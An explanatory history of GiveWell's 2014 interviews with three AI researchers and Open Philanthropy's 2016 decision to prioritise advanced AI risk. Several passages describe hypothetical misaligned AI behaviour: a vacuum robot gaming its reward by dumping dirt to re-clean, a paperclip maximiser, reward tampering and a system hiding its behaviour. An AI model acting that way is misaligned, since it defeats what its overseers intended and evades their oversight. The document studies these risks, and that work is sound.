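# GiveWell's conversations with AI researchers and Open Philanthropy's decision to prioritise AI risk

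## Why GiveWell began asking AI researchers about risk

GiveWell is an American nonprofit that studies charities and advises donors on where their money will do the most good. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started it in 2007. Between February and April 2014, its staff interviewed three senior computer scientists, Tom Mitchell, Stuart Russell and Tom Dietterich, about the social effects of artificial intelligence (AI), including the possible danger from very advanced systems. The interviews, all of which GiveWell published as notes, came near the start of an inquiry that ended in May 2016, when the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaking body that had grown out of GiveWell, made the risks of advanced AI a major priority.

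In its early years GiveWell looked for charities with proven, cheap and repeatable results, largely in international aid. In September 2011 it began GiveWell Labs, which could consider any kind of giving in any sector. Alexander Berger, a senior research analyst at GiveWell, told the researcher Katja Grace in March 2014 that Labs, like GiveWell, was basically asking how best to spend money. GiveWell ran Labs with the foundation Good Ventures, and in August 2014 Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project. Karnofsky told an audience in June 2017 that the project had very recently separated from GiveWell (Open Philanthropy, 2017). It later shortened its name to Open Philanthropy and is now Coefficient Giving. It was giving away more than $100 million a year by the time Wiblin and Harris (2018) interviewed Karnofsky for *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring*.

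The project chose its causes by three tests: importance (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little other people are doing about it) and tractability (whether more work can help). Staff at first spoke of "crowdedness", the opposite of neglectedness. AI risk looked promising on the first two tests, since the stakes might be enormous and few philanthropists were paying attention. But a cause may lack support because everyone has overlooked it, or because the people who know most about it have good reasons to leave it alone. For several years Karnofsky leaned towards the second explanation.

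### What the experts' silence seemed to mean

Karnofsky first encountered the idea in 2007 through people from the community later named effective altruism, whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. They pointed him to Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The Institute worried mainly about what is now called the value alignment problem, which is how to give a capable AI system goals that match what people want. By June 2010, GiveWell's readers had asked several times what it thought of donating to the Institute, according to GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010).

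In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), Karnofsky recalled accepting from the start that extremely powerful AI was possible in principle, could transform society, and would not necessarily have friendly goals. But he doubted his own competence to judge the rest of the Institute's argument, so he looked at who agreed with it. He found almost nobody with relevant-seeming expertise, and treated that as the most important fact about its views. He reasoned that strong counterarguments probably existed, even if he did not know what they were.

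Karnofsky (2011) told Jasen Murray and other Institute staff in a February interview that he shared many of their most controversial views, but that the people who ought to know better mostly ignored them. He wanted to see achievements that outsiders could recognise, such as patents, publications or commercial products. The staff pointed to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who had spent several days in the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal of their ideas and had not found one. Karnofsky thought talking to Tallinn might change his mind.

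Karnofsky and Tallinn spoke by phone on 10 May 2011. Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, joined the call and doubted that the Institute's concepts would apply at all to what actually happened. In the emails that followed, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discussed a suggestion of Karnofsky's that a year later became his best guess at the missing counterargument.

### Tools and agents

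The guess depended on a distinction between two kinds of software, tools and agents, which Karnofsky set out at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* in 2012. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver to follow it, change the settings or ignore it. An agent would do the same calculation and then drive the car.

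A tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action *A* would maximise some parameter *P*, given a data set *D*. A tool then summarises the calculation for a person, including the likely results of *A* and the alternatives to it, whereas an agent carries out *A*. Programmers could separate the two steps in practically all the software Karnofsky knew of, so he expected the same of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly the same range of intellectual abilities as a human. A tool AGI would have no motive to deceive anyone, and it could help people solve the alignment problem, which might make any earlier work on that problem pointless.

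Karnofsky thought the Institute was preparing for the more dangerous kind of system. It hoped to design an agent with a "Friendly" utility function, a formal measure of how good an outcome is that would reasonably match what humans want. Even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument for such a system's safety, he put the chance that switching it on would lead to disaster above 90 per cent. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

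Tallinn had objected to the tool idea in 2011, pointing out that a tool is only one small step from being an agent, because someone could connect it to a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries it for the best action and then performs it. Karnofsky answered that Google Maps does not drive your car unless you connect it to the car, which he thought neither easy nor tempting. Yudkowsky had argued earlier that a system needs goals even to decide how to think, since it must plan what to learn and which calculations to run. Karnofsky found this vague. Others expected people to build agents anyway, in a race for power. Karnofsky replied that anyone reckless enough to do so would be unlikely to apply a theory of Friendliness, and that the remedy was security to prevent such launches. He may be right about the remedy, but his reply does not show that the danger is any smaller.

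He took the experts' silence as a sign that a strong objection probably existed, and he thought the tool–agent distinction might be that objection. Friends in technical fields, outside the Institute's circle, often found the idea intuitive, which encouraged him. But his inference from silence required that a community with the relevant expertise existed and that its members had considered the arguments and found them unconvincing, and in 2012 he had established neither.

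In the same post, he still described global catastrophic risks, those bad enough to change humanity's very long-term course for the worse, as a fairly promising area for philanthropy, and put them on the agenda of GiveWell Labs. But he rejected the case for the Institute, along with an argument he kept hearing from its supporters that stakes so large would justify a donation even if the chance of success was minuscule. The Institute's leading figures also rejected that argument.

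### From San Francisco to the shallow investigation

In 2013 Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and began to meet people who worked professionally on AI and machine learning. Their accounts of what their colleagues thought surprised him. As he recalled in the 2016 Open Philanthropy document, those colleagues seemed largely uninterested in the Institute's questions, or reluctant to raise them for fear of looking unserious, without necessarily having concrete reasons to dismiss the risk. This was second-hand evidence from a circle of friends, but it counted against the idea that experts had a worked-out rebuttal and had not bothered to publish it.

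Karnofsky's view of the technology had changed less. On 27 October 2013 he met Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, together with Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford. According to MIRI's published summary (2014), Karnofsky still expected that it would be best to leave the hardest problems until more advanced "tool-style" AI could help with them. Yudkowsky replied that there might be no time by then. Karnofsky now suggested, though, that academics mainly lacked "cause neutrality", roughly a readiness to choose problems by how much good the work would do. This would explain why they were not working on AI risk, even if they had not refuted the arguments for it.

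Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met again on 16 January 2014. MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014) records his complaint that many people jumped from the size of the stakes to the conclusion without checking whether anyone else was already doing the work, though his own preliminary impression was that such risks were neglected. Yudkowsky asked Karnofsky how much money he would need to control before he tried to fund work on dangers like bioterrorism, nanotechnology and AI, and Karnofsky said it was less than Good Ventures had. In the full transcript (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014), he added that GiveWell would soon have carried out a shallow investigation of every global catastrophic risk on its list. A shallow investigation is a first look at a cause, usually with a time limit, that helps a funder decide whether to study it further.

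The reason for interviewing computer scientists is clearest in emails from the same months (Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser, 2014). Karnofsky wrote that a donor could rationally regard MIRI as an outstanding opportunity either by knowing its people and their record very well or by making a serious independent effort to get the best critiques from people who know AI. Muehlhauser explained the silence differently. He wrote that outsiders have little time, so they ask whether accomplished academics agree with MIRI, and the answer is mostly no. But according to a passage he quoted from Yudkowsky, those academics form their opinions on the subject by "snap judgments rather than detailed modular analysis".

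If he was right, GiveWell could learn little from their disagreement. An interview could help tell the two accounts apart, because a researcher with a real rebuttal should be able to state it.

GiveWell began its shallow investigation of AI that January. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the resulting August 2015 report, says the investigation began by asking why mainstream computer scientists had engaged so little with the arguments for AI risk. Karnofsky had described the two possible answers in June 2014. Either the field was justifiably confident that nobody needed to act yet, or it was failing to act despite a reasonable chance that action would help.

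### How GiveWell made the notes

Berger and Steinhardt conducted the first two interviews, recorded in GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Mitchell on February 19, 2014* (2014) and *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014). Berger conducted the third alone, recorded in GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014). At the October meeting, Steinhardt and Amodei had already called one of Yudkowsky's standard examples implausible: an AI that maximises the number of smiling faces instead of human happiness.

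The three documents are summaries, not transcripts. GiveWell staff wrote up each researcher's major points by topic, mostly in GiveWell's words. GiveWell's *Notes from Research Conversations* explains that participants approved all its notes before publication, and that staff edited some afterwards to correct errors, remove confidential material or add information. The notes are therefore reasonable evidence of what the interviewees were willing to have on record, but much weaker evidence of what they emphasised, where they hesitated, or which remarks were responses to a question. Only the Mitchell notes include a question on the main subject, the threat from extremely intelligent systems. When asking it, GiveWell cited Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook as a place where the concern appears.

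GiveWell also asked the researchers who else it should talk to. Mitchell suggested Eric Horvitz, who had convened a panel on long-term AI futures as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence; Manuela Veloso, its president at the time; and Dietterich, whom Berger interviewed two months later. Russell also suggested Horvitz, along with Bart Selman, Murray Shanahan and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Asking for referrals is a sensible way to find informed people, but it is unlikely to produce a representative sample of the profession. Russell, the most worried of the three, already sat on the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. The public notes also cover only part of what GiveWell heard. In GiveWell's own copy of the August 2015 report, *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), staff wrote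 that they had approached senior computer scientists but that not all the notes were public.

### The other published conversations

Three more sets of notes are relevant, though the August 2015 report does not include them in its opening list of conversations. The earliest, GiveWell's *A Conversation with Carl Shulman on September 25, 2013* (2013), covers global catastrophic risks in general. Shulman was a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Bostrom's group at Oxford.

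The second conversation was not GiveWell's work. In *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (Beckstead 2014), Nick Beckstead asked Ó hÉigeartaigh, a manager of both FHI and CSER, what they could do with more money. Beckstead was employed at FHI and warned readers that he might be biased. The answers give an idea of how small the field was. FHI had a budget of about £700,000 a year for all its subjects, and CSER had started on £60,000 from Tallinn. Ó hÉigeartaigh also credited FHI's efforts to raise awareness with drawing in Russell, which is another reason not to treat Russell as a mainstream researcher who came to the question on his own.

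The third conversation, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom, May 4, 2015* (2015), covers approaches to AI safety, but also neuroscience, nanotechnology and animal welfare. Beckstead had moved to the Open Philanthropy Project by then.

| Date | Who spoke | In the 2015 report's opening list |
|---|---|---|
| February 2011 | Karnofsky with Jasen Murray and others, Singularity Institute | Yes |
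| May 2011 | Karnofsky and Amodei with Jaan Tallinn | Yes |
| 25 September 2013 | Berger and Sean Conley with Carl Shulman | No |
| 27 October 2013 | Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Amodei with MIRI | Yes |
| 16 January 2014 | Karnofsky with MIRI | Yes |
| 19 February 2014 | Berger and Steinhardt with Tom Mitchell | Yes |
| 28 February 2014 | Berger and Steinhardt with Stuart Russell | Yes |
| 24 April 2014 | Beckstead with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | No |
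| 28 April 2014 | Berger with Tom Dietterich | Yes |
| 4 May 2015 | Beckstead with Nick Bostrom | No |

The August 2015 report said that no single source explained recent progress in AI, that staff had learned about it mainly by talking to researchers, and that "extensive conversation notes" from one of these conversations were forthcoming. Those notes have not been found. The Bostrom notes do not fit the description because they are not about recent progress in AI, and GiveWell's copy of the report still listed the promised notes as "forthcoming" in February 2026. They may still exist somewhere in the archive, but the published record of GiveWell's interviews with computer scientists for this inquiry appears to consist of the three from 2014.

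## What Mitchell, Russell and Dietterich said

Mitchell and Dietterich both gave GiveWell reasons to doubt the arguments for AI risk. Mitchell's objection was mainly about researchers' incentives, and Dietterich's most technical objection was about the limits of machine memory. Russell thought the risks already needed attention.

### Mitchell: privacy and viruses first

Mitchell, who chaired the Machine Learning Department at Carnegie Mellon University, talked to Berger and Steinhardt at length about data. Phones and websites were collecting information that could help doctors choose treatments or cities manage traffic, but concerns about privacy and ownership kept people from using it. For example, if a patient turned out to have a very contagious disease, smartphone location records could identify everyone who had been in extended contact with the patient over the past few days. Mitchell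 thought most people saw data as either private or not private, and overlooked how much good a small loss of privacy might do.

He also worried about computer viruses. A virus that controlled someone's phone could send emails in their name and then block the calls they made to fix the problem. Progress in machine learning might make viruses more intelligent, and unscrupulous people would always have a reason to write them.

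Mitchell ranked very advanced AI below both problems. According to GiveWell, he thought it was "probably not a significant concern over the coming decades" (for example, the next 20 to 40 years). That period refers to when people might need to worry, not when human-level AI will arrive. His main reason was that AI researchers, unlike people who write computer viruses, have little to gain from building something that threatens society.

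That argument works better against deliberate harm than against accidents, which were mostly what the Singularity Institute feared. Mitchell could imagine an accident in the very long run. His Never-Ending Language Learner learned language by passively observing the world, and researchers were interested in making such systems more active, perhaps by letting them host web pages or send emails. In 2014 people could mostly understand what these systems learned and why they made their decisions. More sophisticated systems might be harder to understand, and one that was for some reason motivated to hide its behaviour might do something unexpected and harmful. The notes do not explain where such a motive might come from.

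### Russell: a race, and no framework for studying the risk

Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told GiveWell that the incentives to improve AI were immense, because a marginal improvement in an algorithm could earn a company or researcher billions of dollars. He expected a race to improve and deploy the technology once it existed, as with nuclear weapons, and thought regulation might struggle to keep up. He and Mitchell can both be right about incentives, since many people want to build capable AI even though few want to build dangerous AI. That is enough to create a danger if capable systems can do great harm without anyone intending it.

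Russell thought the effects of AI would probably be good on balance, but that the plausible outcomes ranged from very good to very bad. He gave no date for these effects, but he thought the case for waiting was weaker than it had been five to ten years earlier, because progress had accelerated in many parts of the field.

Russell also offered an explanation for his colleagues' silence about AI risk, which GiveWell's investigation had initially focused on. In his view, people associated the subject with science fiction and with a fringe that usually lacked strong technical credentials. Some researchers saw warnings as a technophobic attack on their field. Others did not want to take time away from nearer-term projects, and no international organisation set standards for everyone. Russell ran a workshop called "The Big Picture" in the late 1990s and came away thinking that most people in the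 field were not interested in the long-term effects of major advances.

None of these explanations is a reason to think the risk is small. If Russell was right, Karnofsky should not have inferred from the silence that a good counterargument probably existed. But Russell was explaining the behaviour of people who mostly did not share his concern, and they might have explained it differently.

He thought the main obstacle to research was the lack of a technical framework. He suggested bringing together about a dozen researchers for a week or two. They would then probably need a few years to publish a framework and get some useful results. After that, government funders such as the National Science Foundation (NSF) or DARPA, the American military's research agency, might pay for a full programme, but he thought they were unlikely to do so sooner.

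### Russell's argument about rewards

An AI system that makes decisions needs a way to compare outcomes. Its designers could write a utility function to score them and have the system choose the action with the highest expected score. Russell said it was unclear how to do this without risking unacceptable decisions.

The designers could try to avoid the problem by using reinforcement learning. The system tries different actions, receives a reward signal when it has done something good, and learns to act in ways that bring more reward. The designers don't have to write out the value of every outcome, but they still have to define what triggers the reward, and they can get that wrong.

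Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook, used a robot vacuum cleaner to warn about badly chosen measures of performance. Suppose the designers want a clean floor and give the robot one point for every gram of dirt it picks up. If the floor has 100 grams of dirt on it (the numbers here are invented), a robot that cleans it and stops earns 100 points. A cleverer robot then fetches another 100 grams from outside, drops it on the floor and cleans that up too. After ten rounds of cleaning, it has 1,000 points. This robot is working properly and has learned exactly what the designers rewarded.

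They could reward a clean floor instead, but cleanliness is harder to measure than the weight of the dirt. They would also have to decide how much noise and electricity to allow, and do the same for everything else they care about, because the robot has no reason to protect whatever they leave out.

Russell (2014) later put this in mathematical terms in *Of myths and moonshine*. A system that optimises a function of *n* variables, he argued, when its objective depends on only *k* < *n* of them, will often set the remaining variables to extreme values, because even a tiny gain in the objective outweighs any change in them. The vacuum cleaner's objective includes the dirt it picks up but not the dirt it brings into the house. If people care about one of the neglected variables, the solution may be terrible.

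The owner of a vacuum cleaner can see the mess and switch the machine off, but a much more capable system might be harder to stop. Russell told GiveWell that Bostrom's "paperclip argument" applied both to utility functions and to reinforcement learning. In Bostrom's example, an AI that manages a factory has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and converts first the Earth and then large parts of the universe into paperclips. In August 2015, Open Philanthropy cited Russell's notes and explained that the danger comes from the AI's intense pursuit of the flawed goal people gave it, even if it understands what they wanted.

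A bad reward would lead to catastrophe only if the system were also powerful enough to overcome human resistance and sought its reward out in the world. The vacuum cleaner example establishes neither condition. Open Philanthropy's staff noted that a system might instead tamper with itself to set its reward to the maximum, which need not threaten anyone else. The vacuum cleaner example does show that reinforcement learning still requires someone to specify what people want. The only readily available model Russell could offer for teaching a machine to behave sensibly among humans was child-rearing, which is far from perfect and might not work on machines at all.

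### Agents and theorem-provers

Russell drew a distinction similar to Karnofsky's between agents and tools. An intelligent agent makes decisions, whereas an intelligent theorem-prover can only judge whether propositions are valid. He thought agents carried both greater risks and greater benefits. A superintelligent theorem-prover would still be dangerous, but mostly only as far as people were willing to act on what they learned from it, so the key question would be who could own or use one, and restrictions on nuclear technology might be a model for controlling that. He expected advanced AI to be much easier to police than engineered organisms, since building it would take significant infrastructure and expertise, while nearly anyone could splice genes into bacteria in a rudimentary lab.

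Karnofsky had hoped that a tool AI would help people solve the alignment problem. Russell thought this might work in theory, because a powerful enough theorem-prover could determine whether the design for a superintelligent agent was safe. But a proof of safety needs a formal definition of "safe", and experts disagreed about whether anyone could write one. This is much the same difficulty as with the utility function, so people would still have to do the hardest part of the work themselves.

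### Dietterich: crime now, and doubts about runaway improvement

Dietterich, of Oregon State University, questioned how much anyone could learn from asking AI researchers. He told GiveWell that they might be no better placed to assess safety than the developers of jet propulsion were to predict whether people would use it to break the land speed record or to build bombers. Computer scientists had developed the Internet protocols by the 1980s but did not foresee the huge expansion of the 1990s. Dietterich's doubts are a reason for caution about all three interviews.

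In the near term, he worried about crime. Intelligent malware that mutates over time had not yet appeared, but he considered it feasible. Criminals might also use malware to imitate users of banking websites, or use bots to move share prices by spreading false stories on social networks. He thought automated insider trading might already be happening, and said that nobody in AI specialised in law enforcement.

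Dietterich did not rule out recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and each improvement makes the next one easier. But he saw no evidence that a runaway version was likely. Most systems that learned from experience could not run indefinitely because they ran out of memory, and there had been very little research on how a machine should forget. He had worked on CALO, a DARPA-funded assistant that could run for only about a week before it filled its disks. Some of its researchers went on to develop Apple's Siri, which he said clearly posed no danger of runaway improvement.

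This is the most technical objection in the three sets of notes, and it was a good reason not to fear the learning systems of the time. It is a weaker objection to recursive self-improvement in general. The statistician I. J. Good's classic 1965 version of that idea is about machines that can design better machines. A full disk stops a program that stores everything it experiences, but a system that could do engineering might add storage or work out what to delete. Dietterich also described forgetting as a neglected problem, which doesn't imply that it can't be solved. He may have had an answer to this that isn't in the summary.

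Dietterich also doubted that there were strong economic incentives to develop AGI. He thought it was valuable to automate what machines can do better than people, but saw much less reason to automate what people already do well. However, an employer may prefer a machine that is no better than a person if it is cheaper. Dietterich himself said that machines had eliminated many middle-management jobs.

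Despite his doubts, he cared about safety. He was interested in "mixed autonomy" systems, which act alone but consult a human about difficult decisions, and thought the main challenge was getting them to recognise which decisions are difficult. He also cited work by Oren Etzioni and Dan Weld on the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being. Etzioni and Weld found such laws hard to implement because a machine would have to decide whether an action contributes, directly or indirectly, to an injury. Russell raised a similar problem, the difficulty of turning a sensible instruction in English into a definition a machine can use.

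### Where they agreed and differed

| | Mitchell | Russell | Dietterich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline | Probably no significant concern for 20–40 years | No dates, but risks need attention now | No dates; runaway improvement not ruled out |
| Main risk | Viruses and poor handling of privacy; hidden behaviour by AI in the very long run | Powerful agents with badly specified goals | AI-enabled crime in the near term |
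| Incentives | Few to build AI that threatens society | Immense for better AI; a race is likely | Perhaps weak for AGI |
| What to fund | Privacy research; no specific proposal on advanced AI | A retreat to create a technical framework | Research grants and meetings across disciplines |

Only Mitchell gave a span of years, and none of the three gave a probability. Russell called significant advances "increasingly likely" and Dietterich declined to rule something out, but both remarks could fit a wide range of probabilities. A funder cannot use remarks like these to calculate how AI compares with, say, pandemics.

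They did agree that hardly anyone was studying the subject in an organised way, and that more people should. Mitchell thought it made sense to think "at least a little bit" about it. Dietterich wanted much more investigation, and his suggestions were the easiest for a foundation to act on. He would have welcomed funding for meetings of computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and economists. He thought grants would probably attract academics, although judging the proposals might be hard. He also thought the NSF should become involved in the long run. Funding agencies tended to be less interested in safety than in making AI more capable.

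Russell and Dietterich differed more clearly over autonomous weapons. Russell thought a meaningful treaty might still be possible, partly because military thinkers disagreed about the weapons' benefits. Dietterich worried that violations of a ban would be hard to detect, even with invasive inspections.

### The AAAI panel

All three men talked about the panel on long-term AI futures that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) convened in 2008–09. Horvitz and Selman chaired it, and its members met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. They chose the place partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA. But the biologists had faced urgent questions, while AI researchers called progress in their field somewhat disappointing.

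The panel membership list that AAAI published includes Mitchell and Dietterich but not Russell. Mitchell mentioned the panel as an exception to the general lack of discussion. Dietterich found it interesting but thought it had not produced many concrete results. Russell said its primary conclusion was that the technology was too far in the future to be of present concern.

The panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), gave a slightly different account in their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. They described overall scepticism about an "intelligence explosion" and about large-scale loss of control, and suggested telling the public about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes". The faster progress Russell described would weaken the panel's conclusion if the panel thought the danger was merely distant, but would matter less if it thought the danger was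 unlikely at any date.

Selman, one of the chairs, lends some support to Russell's version. In a later set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, he recalled a general feeling that developments needed careful study but no urgent action. He wrote that five years later a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work.

Even in 2009, the panel's sceptics wanted more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems. Some also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", so that technical work could show how likely one was. The panel achieved a little more than Dietterich suggested, since Horvitz (2014) traced the long-term project described in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* to it.

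Mitchell and Dietterich had also helped present the panel's work at a conference in July 2009, according to IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009). The interim report had already warned about malware that learns about its victims and recommended AI research to protect privacy. So when Mitchell stressed viruses and privacy, and Dietterich stressed malware, they may have drawn partly on the same discussions. Their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it separately.

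### How much the notes can show

GiveWell's notes were cautious because interviewees could edit or block them. In the standard email that appears in GiveWell's *Sharing notes from conversations*, staff promised interviewees that they could change the notes, keep parts confidential or stop publication altogether. Staff also asked to record calls for internal use. GiveWell had tried publishing full transcripts, but interviewees disliked having to read and edit so much. Giving interviewees these rights probably made them more willing to talk, but readers cannot see what anyone removed.

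The broad positions, at least, match what Russell and Dietterich said elsewhere. Russell made the same argument about badly specified goals in a November 2014 essay. Stauth (2015), in *Artificial intelligence systems more apt to fail than to destroy*, reported that in March 2015 Dietterich, by then AAAI's president, still thought mistakes, breakdowns and cyberattacks were more realistic dangers than machines running amok. I found nothing in these public statements to suggest that GiveWell misrepresented either man.

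The sample is a bigger problem. All three researchers were senior academics at American universities, and GiveWell found Dietterich through Mitchell. Everyone Mitchell recommended had served on the AAAI panel, so his suggestions were likely to lead GiveWell to people who had already discussed the question together. Three interviews could show that some leading researchers held certain views, but not how common those views were.

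The question GiveWell asked Mitchell also poses a difficulty, because it cited the "Ethics and Risks" section of Russell and Norvig's textbook. In the extracts in MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013), they warn that an AI with the goal of minimising human suffering might decide to end the human race, since people will always find some way to suffer. Mitchell was therefore responding to a concern that GiveWell had presented partly through Russell's work, nine days before it interviewed Russell. His published answer is about what researchers have an incentive to build and does not address the difficulty of specifying goals. He may have known the argument and found it weak, or he may never have considered it. The notes do not show which, though Karnofsky's old inference from the experts' silence depended on the answer.

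Open Philanthropy also published interviews with other computer scientists, although these three are the only such interviews in the August 2015 report's opening list. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Paul Christiano, May 2, 2015* (2015), Christiano, a doctoral student at Berkeley, argued that a funder concerned about safety would probably reduce the risks by entering the field, even if some of its money sped up AI. Open Philanthropy's *Dr. Peter Eckersley, Chief Computer Scientist, Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2015) covers a conversation with staff that same month about surveillance, autonomous weapons and AGI. Open Philanthropy's *Jacob Steinhardt, Graduate Student in Artificial Intelligence, Stanford University* (2015) covers a conversation that August, in which staff asked Steinhardt, their own adviser, about computer security research that might take decades.

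That brings the published interviews with computer scientists to at least six, but adds no senior AI academics. Open Philanthropy's *Professor Robin Hanson, Associate Professor of Economics, George Mason University* (2016) is devoted to the case against a sudden leap in AI's abilities, but that conversation was with an economist. Hanson's reasons concerned the likely complexity of the human brain, how complex systems usually improve, and how much advantage a single innovation tends to bring. The conversation appeared in April 2016, weeks before the Open Philanthropy Project made AI risk a major priority.

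## What weight the interviews carried in the 2015–2016 decision

Karnofsky gave the 2014 interviews one sentence in his account of why he changed his mind, saying that GiveWell's staff had talked to a few AI researchers about their views. He devoted far more of Open Philanthropy's 2016 document to a book and a conference. His opinion mattered a great deal because the project deliberately gave its leaders' judgement a lot of weight. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) called his shift from sceptic to advocate a major factor in the decision to work on AI risk.

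### Third place in June 2014

Two months after the Dietterich interview, in GiveWell's *Potential global catastrophic risk focus areas* (2014), Berger ranked AI third among the risks he would choose to work on, behind biosecurity (pandemics and biological weapons) and geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate). He wasn't confident that AI should rank even that high.

Berger thought most academic AI researchers did not see the rapid development of powerful autonomous agents as a substantial risk, though they wanted to prepare for accidents and AI-enabled crime. Dietterich had told him something similar, but he cited a set of slides for this view rather than the interviews. Berger named Russell and MIRI as the dissenters.

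He was inclined to defer to the majority. He hesitated because he had not seen a rigorous public assessment by credible AI researchers that justified their lack of concern, and he thought a funder might usefully pay for one, even if it concluded that the majority was right. Accidents and crime raised his interest only a little, because he did not consider them global catastrophic risks. Much of what Mitchell and Dietterich had wanted to discuss was therefore irrelevant to GiveWell.

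Karnofsky added a note of disagreement to the same post. He accepted that most experts saw little to do yet, but he thought the stakes could justify the work even if it would probably achieve nothing. He also guessed that the researchers' inaction did not come from justified confidence. He and his colleague had access to the same interviews but reached different conclusions, and neither gave an interviewee's argument as his reason.

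### The book and the conference

Bostrom published *Superintelligence* later in 2014. He argued that AI might go quickly from human-level ability to far beyond it, and could become an extremely powerful agent with goals that conflict with ours. Karnofsky had skimmed the book before its release and thought it was a clearer, more careful version of what MIRI had been saying for years without much success. He would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore it or pan it.

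Contrary to Karnofsky's expectation, Bostrom's book got a great deal of favourable attention, and Russell agreed publicly that there was a value alignment problem. Karnofsky's friends in machine learning gave him the impression that many of Bostrom's points were new to their colleagues. He said the book's reception caused the most dramatic change in his thinking about the experts' silence.

The reception of *Superintelligence* also led Karnofsky to doubt the tool–agent distinction, which had been his best guess at what the experts were thinking. Critics of the book had every reason to bring up such an argument, but he did not see a single AI researcher do so. He also had technical reasons for doubt, since reinforcement learning might make it easier to build an effective agent than an effective tool, and deep learning made it very hard to see how a system reached its answers. The technical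 case seems stronger because it concerns how the systems work rather than what reviewers happened to write.

GiveWell had paused its investigation when it learned that the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston nonprofit led by MIT professor Max Tegmark, was planning a conference on the subject. According to FLI's *AI conference* (2015), the participants met in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015, with no media present and a promise that nobody would share their statements without permission. Howie Lempel, who worked on global catastrophic risks for the Open Philanthropy Project, attended with Steinhardt.

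On 11 January, Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015) announced the letter that followed. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) lists Mitchell, Russell and Dietterich among the signatories, along with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three leading figures in deep learning. The signatories called for more research to make AI robust and beneficial, and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Few researchers would disagree with that. Loss of control came up only in an attached document on research priorities, as one topic among many.

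Together, the letter and reports from the conference persuaded Karnofsky that his earlier guess about strong hidden counterarguments was wrong, though he did not take the letter as a clear endorsement of Bostrom's arguments. Because the conference was private, outsiders cannot judge how much those reports should have influenced him.

In March 2015, Open Philanthropy called the conference "a major update" but still ranked biosecurity first. It put AI in a second group with geoengineering, geomagnetic storms and work that addressed several risks at once. Staff were now unsure how neglected AI risk was, because Elon Musk had just committed $10 million to FLI's research programme and they did not know what would be left to fund. The events that had convinced Karnofsky might also have convinced other donors.

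### The report and the first grant

The August 2015 report lists the notes of all three interviews but quotes only Russell's. Open Philanthropy discussed surveillance and cyberattacks, which are close to Mitchell's and Dietterich's concerns, but cited Amodei and Steinhardt instead. It did not discuss Mitchell's argument about researchers' incentives or Dietterich's about computer memory.

They referred readers to an Edge.org discussion of Bostrom's book for the case against worrying, and considered the discussion representative of that case and largely unconvincing. They agreed with Russell, who had taken part in it, that many of the critics were mistakenly arguing against the idea of a conscious machine with hostile feelings instead of one with a badly specified goal.

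The report describes Russell's views but almost none of Mitchell's and Dietterich's reasons for doubt. The two may still have had some influence despite the missing citations, since staff also relied on many informal conversations.

The project made its first large AI grant at about the same time. FLI had about $6 million of Musk's money to distribute in its first round, and nearly 300 applicants asked for a total of about $100 million. Lempel and Amodei reviewed the early proposals and found that FLI would have to reject promising ones. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) records that the project contributed $1,186,000 so that FLI could fund all the proposals its review panel thought strongest.

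FLI funded 37 projects, including one led by Russell on how machines might learn human values. Another, led by Dietterich, was about systems that detect and explain anomalies, a topic close to the interests he had described to Berger. GiveWell did not say which projects its money had paid for. The large number of applications supported Dietterich's prediction that grants would attract academics, though people apply for grants for many reasons.

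### Where the 10 per cent came from

By May 2016, the project was thinking in terms of "transformative AI", meaning AI that brings a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 per cent or more. He was only fairly confident in that figure, but highly confident that a thorough investigation would produce an estimate of at least 1 per cent.

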